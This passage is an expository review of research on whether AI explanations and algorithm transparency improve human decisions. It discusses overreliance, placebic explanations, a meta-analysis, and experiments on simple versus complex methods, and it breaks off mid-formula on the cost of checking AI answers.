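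A judge has the same problem, because someone imprisoned on the advice of a risk tool has no chance to show that he would have stayed out of trouble. War planners are worse off still. They see the results of only the plan they carry out, and wars are too rare and too different to provide ten comparable cases. A bank could test its system by lending to a few randomly chosen applicants whom the system would refuse, and accept the losses, but a court could hardly release prisoners on the same basis, and an army cannot repeat a war to try another plan.

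An institution can sometimes keep a record that no individual could. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) gives the example of an American surgical risk calculator built from the records of 1.4 million patients at 393 hospitals. The hospitals had recorded who died and who had complications, so the developers could check every prediction. But a surgeon who uses the calculator sees only a tiny part of that record and has to take the rest on trust as a statistic, the kind of evidence that moved the Spanish clinicians least. A system can therefore have an excellent record that its users give little weight.

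Other kinds of output cannot be checked by waiting for an outcome. When a language model answers a medical question, there is no single correct paragraph to compare its answer with. Clinicians have to check the answer against the evidence and judge whether it is correct, complete and safe, and they cannot do this as fast as the model writes.

People who get little feedback often judge a system by how frequently it agrees with them, according to a 2021 study by Lu and Yin that Ahn and colleagues cite. This is reasonable if their own judgement is good. But if a loan officer and a system are both too hard on taxi drivers, she will count their shared mistakes as evidence that the system is reliable.

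People also don't always learn from outcomes they can see. In *Doctors vs. algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians saw an AI's classification of patients into two types, although both types were equally sensitive to the treatment. The physicians generally trusted the classification and struggled to learn from the evidence against it. In a second experiment, the treatment did not work for anyone, and they failed to notice that too. Their task was harder than that of the speed-dating participants, who could compare each prediction with a yes or no. The physicians had to find a pattern across many patients, which is closer to what a judge or loan officer would have to do.

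### Can an explanation take the place of a record?

New users seem to want explanations partly because they have no experience with the system. In *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (2026), a small study of an AI tool for researchers, eight of the nine novices stressed transparency and explanations. The experienced users all talked about accuracy, reliability and familiarity, and some said consistently correct outputs had made them more confident over time. Several experienced users still valued references or reasons.

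An explanation can provide some evidence before any outcome is known. For instance, a judge could notice that a risk tool had counted a dismissed charge. This is possible only if the explanation is faithful and refers to something the person can check.

But a prediction's accuracy depends largely on how much weight each fact gets, and the judge can't check those weights from an explanation, just as the loan officer can't check them from her chart. The only way to check them is to see how often people like the defendant reoffend. Sensible-looking reasons therefore don't show that a system is accurate, though an explanation can still expose a bad one.

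People may wrongly treat an explanation as a substitute for evidence that a system is accurate. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 clinicians became significantly more confident in their decisions when they used an AI system that let them inspect its reasoning, but their diagnoses did not become significantly more accurate. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real improvement. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes other research with a similar pattern, in which explanations changed how much weight clinicians gave to AI advice without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

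When outcomes are missing, looking for a partial track record is better than relying on explanations alone. A bank can test its system on old loans whose outcomes it already knows. A military staff can check an AI planner's smaller predictions, such as how long a convoy will take to reach a port, even if it cannot check the plan as a whole. These tests are useful only to the extent that the test cases resemble the real decision. Accurate convoy predictions are weak evidence that the planner can predict how an enemy government will respond to an attack.

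## The case that explanations persuade even when the AI is wrong

Some researchers agree that explanations make people rely on AI more, but see this as the problem. Kim, Vaughan and Liao (2025) write that people often trust and follow a system more just because it gives an explanation, even if the system does not deserve the extra trust. On this view, a loan officer who sees a chart explaining each estimate will follow the system more often, whether it is right or wrong.

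Suppose she has to predict whether each of 100 applicants will repay, and the system predicts yes or no for each. Its predictions are correct for 80 applicants and wrong for 20. Because there are only two possible predictions, she is right whenever she follows a correct one or rejects a wrong one.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follows the system when it is right (80 cases) | 60 | 66 |
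| Follows the system when it is wrong (20 cases) | 10 | 18 |
| Follows the system in total | 70 | 84 |
| Makes the correct decision | 60 + 10 = 70 | 66 + 2 = 68 |

With explanations, she follows the system's advice in 84 cases instead of 70, but gets 68 decisions right instead of 70. She gets six more right by accepting more good advice, and eight more wrong by accepting more bad advice. A researcher who counted only how often she followed the system would report that the explanations had worked.

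The same sum works for any system. If p is the share of cases in which the system is right, a is the rise in how often she follows right advice, and b is the rise in how often she follows wrong advice, then:

change in accuracy = p × a − (1 − p) × b

Here a is 6/80, or 0.075, and b is 8/20, or 0.40. The change is 0.8 × 0.075 − 0.2 × 0.40 = −0.02, which is two decisions in 100.

The explanations did harm only because they were much more persuasive when the AI was wrong. If they had raised both rates by 10 percentage points, she would have gained eight correct decisions and lost two. When a system is usually right, pushing people towards its advice indiscriminately still tends to improve their decisions. So an experiment can find that explanations make people more accurate even if the explanations don't help them tell good advice from bad.

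### When people are as accurate as the AI

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) argued in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in earlier research, anything that made people copy the AI more would have looked like a success. They listed eight tasks on which explanations had seemed to help people make better decisions, and in every case the AI would have done better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time, so those people would have done best by copying it.

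Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so people gained nothing by copying the AI. They could do better only by catching its mistakes while using its answers to correct some of their own. Explanations should help them do both.

Participants classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions right. In pilot tests, people working alone scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the LSAT. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online and ended up with about 100 for each version of each task.

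Some participants worked alone. Others saw the AI's answer and its confidence in that answer as a percentage. The rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, this was usually highlighting on the words that had counted most towards the AI's answer. For the LSAT, it was a short argument that one of the researchers had prepared using a test-preparation book. Some explanations supported only the AI's answer, some also made a case for the runner-up, and some included the runner-up only when the AI's confidence was low. Participants found out after each answer whether they were right, and they earned more money for accuracy.

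On all three tasks, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence did better than either the AI or people working alone. For beer reviews, they scored 89%, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for people alone. Adding explanations made no significant difference on any task. For example, people scored 88% on beer reviews when the AI's answer came with highlighted words as an explanation.

On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The overall scores hid these opposite effects. On the book reviews, when the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than people who saw only the AI's confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes about books on their own, and so learned to rely on it less. Task complexity probably doesn't account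 for the difference, since beer and book reviews took about the same time to judge and LSAT questions took over three times as long.

The AI was right about 84% of the 50 reviews, so it made only eight mistakes, and everyone judging the same kind of review saw the same eight. The result for each task could therefore depend a good deal on which reviews the AI got wrong. Still, an earlier pilot with beer reviews and a simpler model had shown the same pattern. Participants' comments also suggest that few of them used explanations to check the AI. In the sample the researchers analysed, 17 people mentioned using an explanation to test the AI's reasoning and 29 mentioned using it to read faster.

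Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, found a similar split among 257 medical students in China. The students gave probabilities for possible diagnoses in 15 real cases before and after seeing advice from the language model GPT-4, which was right 73.4% of the time. Explanations raised their accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. The effects were largest among students who had been unsure of the diagnosis, who gained 13.8 points when the advice was right and lost 14.4 when it was wrong.

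Khanna and colleagues put the overall benefit at 3.2 points, but this seems to leave out the losses. The formula gives 0.734 × 4.3 − 0.266 × 4.6, or about 1.9 points. A hospital might reasonably accept that trade-off, but the benefit depends on the model usually being right. If the model were right only half the time and the two effects stayed the same, explanations would do slightly more harm than good. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tests language models' explanations on an even split of right and wrong answers, so participants cannot improve their scores just by agreeing more often.

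iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes, in less detail, a study of people screening real applications to a social impact competition run through MIT Solve. AI recommendations without explanations improved their decisions. Adding a written explanation made them more likely to follow the recommendations and less likely to challenge the AI when it was wrong, but did not improve their decisions.

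### Misleading scores for job applicants

In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, a study led from Saarland University in Germany, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to rate six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk, from 0 to 100% suitable. Unlike a yes-or-no task, this scale lets researchers see whether bad advice has moved someone part of the way. Participants saw each applicant's CV and a score from an AI system. Three scores matched the average judgement of six psychology graduate students, and the other three were 40% too low. Half of the participants also saw a chart of how five features, such as work experience and English skills, had raised or lowered each score.

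The charts for the wrong scores contained clues that the scores were wrong. One applicant spoke fluent English and had an above-average final grade, but the chart showed both counting against them. The researchers expected people to compare the chart with the CV, notice the mismatch and move away from the score.

People who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who did not. When the scores were accurate, the charts made little difference. Participants did notice the errors, because their ratings were on average 27 points away from the wrong scores and only 15 points away from the accurate ones. The charts' effect was fairly small. A randomly chosen person with charts would be closer to the wrong scores than a randomly chosen person without them about 60% of the time.

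This resembles the loan officer's 100 cases, where explanations increased acceptance of bad advice more than good advice, rather than the medical students' results, where the effect was nearly even. But Hunsicker and colleagues' task design may partly explain this. An accurate score was probably close to what people would have said anyway, so a chart could change little. Participants also saw the score before giving their own rating, so the researchers could measure only how far the final ratings were from the score, not the weight of advice.

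The study measured attitudes as well as behaviour. After each applicant, participants said how much they trusted the algorithm, and the charts made no detectable difference to their answers. People with charts reported understanding the system better, at 3.04 on a five-point scale compared with 2.58 for those without. A bank that tested such charts only with a trust questionnaire would conclude that they were harmless, even though they increased people's reliance on wrong scores.

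However, the comparison between accurate and wrong scores was exploratory, and the main prediction about explanations had failed. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001 for the difference between the two effects, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.007. That is still fairly strong evidence, though another team should repeat the experiment with smaller errors and with scores that are too high.

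### Reasons with nothing in them

If the presence of an explanation matters more than its content, an empty explanation should work almost as well as a real one. Psychologists call empty explanations "placebic", after placebos. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) follows the best-known example, a 1978 study by Langer and colleagues. In that study, a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first. For a small job, 60% agreed when she gave no reason, 94% when she said she was in a rush, and 93% when she said it was "because I have to make copies", a reason that applies to everyone using a photocopier.

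Eiband and colleagues ran a similar study with a diet app, asking 30 people to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. One group got no explanations. A second got empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". A third got real ones, which described how the app calculated calories and nutrients and gave its level of certainty. None of the ten people without explanations chose the salad, but four of the ten in each of the other groups did. Those two groups also generally rated their trust in the app and their understanding of it higher.

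These groups are very small. If four of the 20 people in the first two groups would have chosen salad anyway, all four would have landed in the same group by chance about 9% of the time. The empty explanations also had some content. One included a promise that the user would "reach the best result with the recommendation", and the four people in that group who chose salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. They may have responded to the promise rather than to the feeling of having been given a reason.

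Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, ran a larger experiment in which 189 people chose the best age for someone to start claiming a US state pension. After each of ten practice cases, one group read a useful explanation, for example that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. A second group read an empty explanation, for example that claiming at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". A third group read none. All three groups then did ten more cases without help.

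People given useful explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 years for people given empty ones and 2.87 for people given none. But the two groups given explanations were equally satisfied with the AI. Apparently, people can enjoy being given an explanation without noticing that it taught them nothing. These measures of satisfaction and learning don't show that empty explanations make people follow bad advice, and people given empty explanations were no more satisfied with the practice session than people given none.

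Evidence on whether empty reasons change behaviour is mixed. In *The Drawback of Insight* (2024), Pias, Akter and colleagues asked 225 participants to rate an AI's labels for blurred pictures. Some labels came with reasons such as "because it looks like a trophy". Shymanski and colleagues cite this experiment as showing that empty reasons strongly increase agreement with an AI, but participants who were more anxious by temperament, or less comfortable with technology, agreed with the AI more when it gave no reasons. Shymanski and colleagues also describe a 2021 experiment by Liu in which empty explanations increased trust only when people thought the explanations came from a human.

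In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. People who got explanations that sounded plausible but did not reflect how the AI worked were less likely to follow the AI than people who got no explanation.

The photocopier study involved a small favour, and Langer and colleagues thought people would examine a reason more carefully if they had cause to. A loan officer about to refuse a good customer has cause to, so an empty reason would probably affect her less than someone choosing lunch.

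### How much explanations add to decisions

If explanations make people more likely to follow good and bad advice alike, their average effect on decisions should be small. Haag's meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), combined 33 studies from 27 articles. All the studies measured how often people chose the right answer, so the results show effects on accuracy, not on trust or reliance.

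In one comparison, with 4,589 participants, people who had an AI's advice with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76) than people who had no help. In the other, with 7,706 participants, people who had AI advice with explanations did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who had the advice without them, so most of the benefit came from the advice itself. If results followed a bell curve, a person with explanations would beat a person without them only 52 or 53 times in 100.

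Haag also checked whether the added benefit of explanations depended on the quality of the study or the kind of explanation.

| Studies comparing AI advice with and without explanations | Average effect | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns about bias | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
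| Feature importance | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The least reliable studies reported the largest benefits. Without those studies, the average falls to 0.07 and its interval includes zero. The differences between kinds of explanation were small enough to be due to chance, so the table doesn't justify preferring charts to counterfactuals.

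We would expect an average this close to zero if gains and losses nearly cancelled out, but also if most people ignored the explanations. Haag did not separate the cases in which the AI was right from those in which it was wrong, so we can't tell from the meta-analysis which happened. The result does make it less likely that explanations greatly increased reliance on good and bad advice alike. If they had, and the AI was usually more accurate than the participants, as in the studies that Bansal and colleagues listed, accuracy should have risen more.

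### Are poor explanations to blame?

Defenders of explanations can reply that these experiments mostly show that poor explanations mislead people. A good explanation should lower trust when the system is wrong. For example, a chart showing that the system had counted the electrician's postcode against him would make people trust its decision less.

There is good evidence that people's trust depends on what an explanation says, not only on whether they get one. In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), people answered questions about cooking videos with an AI's help, and they agreed with the AI less when its explanations belonged to other questions. In an earlier experiment by the same team, people who saw meaningless explanations underestimated the AI's accuracy. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) reports that unfaithful explanations lowered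 stated trust in a system that was right 76% of the time, and that none of the explanations made people trust a system that was right 3% of the time.

But people can respond to an explanation's content without detecting errors in the answer. In the cooking experiment, the AI gave the same answers whether or not the explanations matched, so people who saw mismatched explanations became warier of the AI even though it was just as accurate. They were treating the quality of the explanation as a sign of how good the answer was. This helps only if better explanations come with better answers, and a wrong answer can have a very sensible explanation.

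In *BiasX* (2023), people judged whether online posts were toxic. They were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they saw experts' explanations of the prejudice a post implied. Explanations from a model had mixed effects, partly because some were wrong. In one case, the model's explanation described a toxic post as harmless and misled many of the people judging it.

Writing better explanations is unlikely to solve the problem on its own. Bansal and colleagues also tested explanations by human experts, and these helped no more than the AI's own. The experts had written the best case they could for each answer, including the wrong ones, and a better argument for a wrong answer is more misleading. Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations should be informative rather than just convincing. Their example is a medical model whose general workings doctors could inspect. The doctors became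 suspicious when they saw that it treated a history of asthma as lowering a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

The DARPA programme's finding that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong also supports the defenders. The Saarland experiment is harder for them to explain, because its charts contained the evidence that the scores were wrong. To use that evidence, participants had to check the charts against the CV, and many seem not to have done so. People may be more willing to make that effort when they have something to gain, since Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* reports that overreliance fell when researchers paid a bonus for correct answers.

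## Does understanding the method help only when the method is simple?

Perhaps many people in the Saarland experiment missed the clues in their charts because comparing each chart with a CV was too much work. This would fit the popular view that learning how a system works makes people trust it if the method is simple but does little if it is complex. On this view, a bank that uses a points scorecard should show it to the loan officer, but would gain little by describing the method to her if it used a thousand decision trees instead.

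### Where the claim comes from

The claim that understanding helps only when the method is simple does not seem to come from any one experiment. Lee and See came close to it in 2004 with their argument about trust in machines that nobody fully understands. According to Gong, Tang and Peng, in *The effect of subjective understanding on patients’ trust*, Lee and See also held that understanding a technology gives people a steadier kind of trust than good performance alone. Together, these ideas suggest that understanding can support trust in a simple machine, but something else has to support it in a complex one. However, Lee and See were reviewing other people's research and building a theory, and they did not explain simple and complex machines to different people and compare the results.

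In 2018, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* noted that people often assumed a model was easier to interpret if it used few features and showed its workings, but had rarely tested this formally. Based on part of that assumption, the paper predicted that people would follow a two-feature model with visible workings more closely than an eight-feature model with hidden workings, but the prediction failed.

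The assumption persists anyway. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) describes social media users who want simpler feeds, such as one showing the newest posts first, because they struggle to predict what the complex ones will do. No controlled experiment seems to have established the assumption in its popular form, although several support parts of it.

### Why complexity might matter

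People can keep only a handful of things in mind at once. If a bank scores loan applicants with a six-line scorecard, a loan officer can go through the lines and see how an electrician got his score. If the bank instead uses a thousand decision trees and each applies ten tests to his file, she would have to follow 10,000 results. She could read an accurate description of that procedure and still not know what it would predict for the next applicant.

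However, the number of steps is a poor guide to whether people can predict a system. A language model that ranks posts by how angry they sound carries out billions of calculations, but most people could guess which posts it would rank highest. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* proposes that people can predict an algorithm if and only if it is "available", "compact" and "aligned". Roughly, this means the algorithm uses a single idea that people already have and applies it as they would. If this is right, some complex methods are easy to predict, which is the kind of understanding that matters to a user.

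Too much information can also make people miss things they would otherwise have noticed. A loan officer reading a chart with forty bars may not spot that the electrician's file lists the same debt twice. Zhang, Hall and colleagues (2022) note in *Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI* that information overload was often a problem in the DARPA programme's user studies.

A third reason is that people tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, and Gong and colleagues trace it to a 2002 paper by Rozenblit and Keil. Someone may feel sure she knows how a zip works until she has to explain it. A short explanation of an AI system could leave this overconfidence intact, while a long one could make people realise how much they don't follow. Simple explanations would then raise trust more than complex ones, even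 if they taught people less.

Gong and colleagues studied this feeling among patients at a Chinese hospital where either a pharmacist or a robot could prepare the drugs for an infusion. They told 200 patients that the two did not differ significantly in performance and asked them to choose one. All but 13 chose the pharmacist. In later experiments with imagined illnesses, the researchers attributed people's lower trust in the robot to a feeling that they did not understand it and an illusion that they understood the pharmacist. Telling people about the robot's work raised both their sense of understanding and their trust. Cadario and colleagues found something similar with skin cancer, but neither team compared a simple method with a complex one.

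Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak, in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, report that people can get this illusion of understanding an algorithm just from believing that an explanation is available, without reading it. This can lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason. A loan officer might feel better informed because her screen has a link marked "How we calculated this". If she never clicks on it, she would feel equally informed whether it led to a scorecard or to the thousand trees.

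### Longer and shorter explanations

Some researchers have varied how much they explain while keeping the AI the same. René Kizilcec did this with an algorithm that adjusted students' grades. According to WARC, a marketing research service, he had been in a Stanford class in 2014 whose professor explained how an algorithm would correct for differences between markers, and received many complaints. For *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec ran an experiment with 103 students on Coursera, an online learning platform where students grade one another's essays.

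He gave each student one of three amounts of information about how the system had calculated their grade. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they also got an explanation. But those who got both an explanation and the raw data behind their grade trusted the system no more than those who were told very little, and may have trusted it less. Each group must have had few disappointed students, so the exact pattern is uncertain.

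Ferguson, Franklin and Lagnado (2022), in *Explanations that backfire*, found something similar. They split 573 participants into eight groups of about 72. Four groups judged an AI that decided which patients to treat first, and the other four judged one that predicted whether offenders would reoffend. For each AI, one group got no explanation, and the other three got either an opaque, a simple or a detailed explanation.

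Opaque explanations lowered trust and understanding. Simple explanations had stronger effects on both than detailed ones, although they contained less information. The researchers had not expected this and discuss information overload as a possible reason. The amount of explanation did not affect people's attitudes towards using AI or how fair they thought the AI was. The one-page published summary includes no effect sizes, so the advantage of simple explanations could be large or small.

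At Cardiff University, Zhang and colleagues got a nearly opposite result. They asked 57 psychology undergraduates to work out which of two regions a wine came from, using seven measurements such as its alcohol content and colour intensity. They told the students that an AI had learned to do this almost perfectly. Most of the students also saw a decision tree, a simplified imitation of the AI's method. The smallest tree had one level and one question. A tree with two levels can contain three questions and one with three levels can contain seven, but classifying any one wine takes at most three.

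The students rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 9, and those with larger trees tended to trust it more. Students whose trees had one or two levels generally trusted it less than students who saw no tree. Tree size made little difference to how many wines students got right, but those with the largest tree spent about three times as long on each wine as those with the smallest.

The comparison with students who had no tree is only suggestive, because each group had only about 14 students and Zhang and colleagues report no statistical test of it. The result makes some sense, though, since a student who hears that an AI is almost perfect and then sees that its method apparently comes down to one question has a reason to doubt either the AI or the tree. Larger trees also imitate an AI more closely, so the students who saw them may have been responding to the explanation's accuracy rather than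 its length. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that students who had worked hard with a large tree may have persuaded themselves that the system must be worth the effort.

The Cardiff results and those of Ferguson and colleagues can both be right if trust rises as an explanation becomes fuller and falls once it becomes too long. Kizilcec's results follow this pattern. A tree with seven questions fits on one screen and may be closer to Ferguson's simple explanations than to her detailed ones. Zhang and colleagues also expect larger trees to eventually stop helping, because each additional question takes effort and gives the user another chance to make a mistake. But none of these studies tested enough lengths to find where trust peaks.

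They also varied only the explanation. To find out whether the method matters, researchers have to vary the method.

### Two features or eight

The team behind *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* did so in four experiments with 3,800 participants, most of whom estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone could see the same eight facts about each apartment. In the first three experiments, some participants had a model that used only two of these facts, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others had a model that used all eight. Some could see the model's formula and others saw only its prediction. The visible two-feature formula was:

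predicted price = fixed amount + $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet

The researchers chose the ordinary apartments in the test so that both models gave the same prediction after rounding. Any difference in people's behaviour therefore had to come from how the model looked to them.

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they had understood it. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model. The third experiment also measured weight of advice, which did not differ significantly either. In the first experiment, people who saw the simple formula reported more confidence in the model's predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but their own estimates were no closer to those predictions. The difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment.

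These results count against the idea that understanding a simple method makes people rely on it. They are not quite decisive, because the main comparison changed two things at once. Participants with the simple formula could see how the model worked, which might have increased their reliance, but they could also see that it ignored six of the eight facts in front of them. The researchers accept that some people may have thought the model too crude for the job. If so, their dislike of the formula could have cancelled out any increase in reliance from understanding it.

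The evidence is stronger for the half of the claim about complex methods. Showing people a complicated formula seems to have been worse than showing them no formula. In the first two experiments, people who saw the full eight-feature formula were the worst at guessing the model's predictions. They also departed furthest from its advice and made the largest errors about the true prices. The researchers had not predicted this and noticed it only afterwards, but it happened in both experiments.

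The experiments also included apartments for which the model made large mistakes. Its formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than an apartment of the same size with one bathroom. People who could see the formula could have noticed this problem. Yet in the first, second and fourth experiments, their estimates stayed closer to the inflated price than those of people who could not see the formula, which means that transparency increased overreliance.

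The researchers think the formula overloaded people with information, so they failed to notice how odd the apartment was. The fourth experiment tested this by warning some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who were warned, people who could see the formula no longer differed significantly from people who couldn't. This fits the overload explanation but doesn't prove it, because warning both groups about the problem would probably shrink the difference whatever had caused it.

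The fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, so the harm also occurred with a simple method. "Overload" seems too strong a word for the effect of two weights and a fixed amount. Perhaps the formula drew people's attention to the arithmetic and away from the apartment. A loan officer with a six-line scorecard could make the same mistake by checking that the points add up without asking whether an electrician's slow January should count as a loss of income.

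No such harm appeared in the third experiment, where people had estimated the price of every apartment before they learned that there was a model. Estimating first may have forced them to look at each apartment properly. The researchers suggest that practitioners could also make their own estimates before seeing a model's advice, but did not compare the two procedures within a single experiment.

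### When a simple method disappoints

The most direct evidence against the claim comes from four researchers at the University of Cologne. They had built a tool that recommended which spare parts a large equipment manufacturer should stock. The company showed its planners how the tool worked because it expected this to make them follow the recommendations more closely. The planners said they appreciated the explanation, but nobody knew whether it had changed what they did.

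The researchers gave a similar problem to 450 operations management students. About 94% of them said they would like advice from an algorithm, and about as many wanted to know how it worked. The students then had to choose which spare parts to stock without exceeding a weight limit. The algorithm ranked the parts by value per unit of weight and took them from the top until it reached the limit. Students who were told how the algorithm worked followed its advice less often than students who got the same advice without the explanation.

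In *Keep It Mystic?*, an earlier laboratory experiment, Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues had found much the same with forecasts. Explaining a simple method that gave the best possible advice helped people understand it but made them value and use the advice less, and perform worse. Those studies tested only simple methods, so the team could not tell whether people would react the same way to a complex one.

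In *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021) compared the two in a preregistered experiment, recording their plan before they collected the data. The 509 participants saw charts of ten products' sales over the past ten periods and forecast sales in the next period. They then saw an algorithm's forecasts and could revise their own. They earned more money for more accurate forecasts.

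All participants got the same advice. One group learned only that an algorithm had produced it. Another group learned that the algorithm averaged the last ten periods. The third group learned that it was a neural network, a program trained on 100,000 similar sales histories to make forecasts. This group also got an explanation of how such networks work and the calculations needed to reproduce the forecast. The researchers designed the task so that the average and the network gave identical forecasts.

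| What participants learned about the method | Felt understanding (1 to 7) | Weight of advice | Average error (units) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 3.65 | 0.493 | 111.2 |
| It takes an average | 6.36 | 0.365 | 135.0 |
| It uses a neural network | 4.64 | 0.556 | 106.8 |

Transparency lowered people's use of the simple method's advice and raised their use of the complex method's. If someone first forecast sales of 900 units and the advice was 1,000, these average weights would put their final forecast at about 949 if they knew nothing about the method, 936 if they knew it was an average and 956 if they knew it was a neural network. The evidence for the fall is strong (p < 0.001), while the rise is smaller and less certain (p = 0.019).

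People who learned about the average understood the method best and relied on it least. Relying on it less made them less accurate, with errors 21% larger than those of people who knew nothing about the method. The algorithm's average error was only 66.2 units, so everyone would have done better to follow it more closely.

Haubitz and colleagues attribute this to people's expectations of algorithms. They cite a survey of 226 people by Logg and colleagues in which only 14% thought of an algorithm as a single formula or piece of logic. Most people seem to expect something more elaborate, so a plain average disappoints them. To test this, the researchers asked participants who had learned about a method to rate it from 1 (too simple for the task) to 7 (too complex), with 4 meaning "appropriate". Each point below 4 was associated with a weight of advice about 0.15 lower. Finding the method too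 complex made no detectable difference.

Participants gave this rating after their final forecasts, so it cannot show what caused what. Someone who had ignored the advice might have justified herself by calling the method too simple. *The risk of algorithm transparency* (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of the same paper, reports a second experiment that makes the researchers' account more convincing. They repeated the forecasting task but first told participants that sales of each product fluctuated randomly around a constant level. An average is clearly a good method for such a product. This time, learning about the average did not significantly change how much participants used its advice.

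Learning about the complex method, which was now a regression that checked the sales history for a trend, did not either. So the evidence that transparency makes people use a complex method more comes from one modest difference in one experiment. The team revised the paper's conclusion accordingly. In 2021 they wrote that the effect of transparency depended on how complex the algorithm was, but by 2022 they had concluded that the effect depended on whether people thought the algorithm was too simple for the task.

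People may also have had a better reason than disappointment for ignoring the average. In the first experiment, nobody had told them that the sales had no trend. Someone who saw sales rise over the last three periods on a chart could reasonably worry that an average would miss the rise, because it counts the oldest period as heavily as the latest. They might have expected a neural network to detect it. That worry disappeared once the researchers explained that there was no trend. This account fits the results about as well as disappointment does.

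### Stated trust and actual use

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies varied and measured different things. Ferguson and colleagues changed the explanation and asked people for their opinions, while the Cologne team changed the method and recorded how far people moved towards its advice. Short explanations could therefore raise stated trust even if simple methods lower reliance. A bank's loan officer could be grateful for a clear one-page description of a scorecard and still take the scorecard less seriously after reading it.

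The apartment experiments give some reason to think that stated trust is a weaker guide here than behaviour, because the people who expressed more confidence in the simple model did not follow it more. For a bank that wants to know what its officers will do, the behavioural results should count for more. On those results, the claim is wrong about simple methods, since understanding one either made no difference to ordinary decisions or reduced reliance.

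The behavioural results conflict for complex methods. People who saw the eight-feature apartment formula departed further from the advice, while those who learned about the neural network moved closer to the advice. Learning about the regression made no significant difference. One possible reason is that the formula stayed on the screen, where it could distract people, whereas people read about the neural network before they revised their forecasts. Another is that the formula looked wrong because it subtracted value for each additional room, to correct for overlap with the number of bedrooms. The researchers suspect that this confused people or made them question the model.

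It is also unclear why the simple apartment formula did not put people off as the average did. Perhaps they learned something new from it. Few people know what a square foot is worth on the Upper West Side of New York, but anyone can look at ten points on a chart and guess their average. People may discount a simple method mainly when they believe they could have done the same thing themselves. If so, the loan officer would give little weight to a scorecard that repeated her own rules of thumb, and more to an equally short one that contained what the bank had learned from 60,000 loans.

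The Cologne experiments also have limits. Participants earned about $1.36 for ten minutes' work. Another 626 people failed the comprehension questions and could not take part, so those who remained were probably more careful readers than most. The advice was as good as the data allowed. With a poor algorithm, a method that looked too simple might have been a useful warning, and relying less on the advice would have been right.

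The researchers advise managers to be careful about revealing simple methods. If a bank followed this advice by hiding its scorecard, its officers would keep relying on the scorecard but would be unable to notice when it did not suit an applicant. The second forecasting experiment suggests that it is better to tell people why a simple method is good enough for the task. The researchers gave everyone in the experiment that information, so its effect can be seen only by comparing them with different participants from sixteen months earlier. A direct test would give some people only the method and others both the method and the reason for choosing it.

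## Hard tasks, easy tasks and the cost of checking an answer

Some researchers think explanations help a loan officer decide whether to believe a model's estimate mainly when they make the estimate easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people who follow wrong advice have often chosen not to check it, because checking takes effort and they don't expect to gain enough from it.

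Suppose someone has to say which of four exits leads out of a large maze, and an AI tells her it is exit C. To check this, she has to solve the maze herself. But if the AI also draws its route in red, she can follow the line and see whether it goes through a wall.

### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues describe this trade-off in words, but a simple rule captures most of it. A person checks when

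(1 − p) × d × G > c

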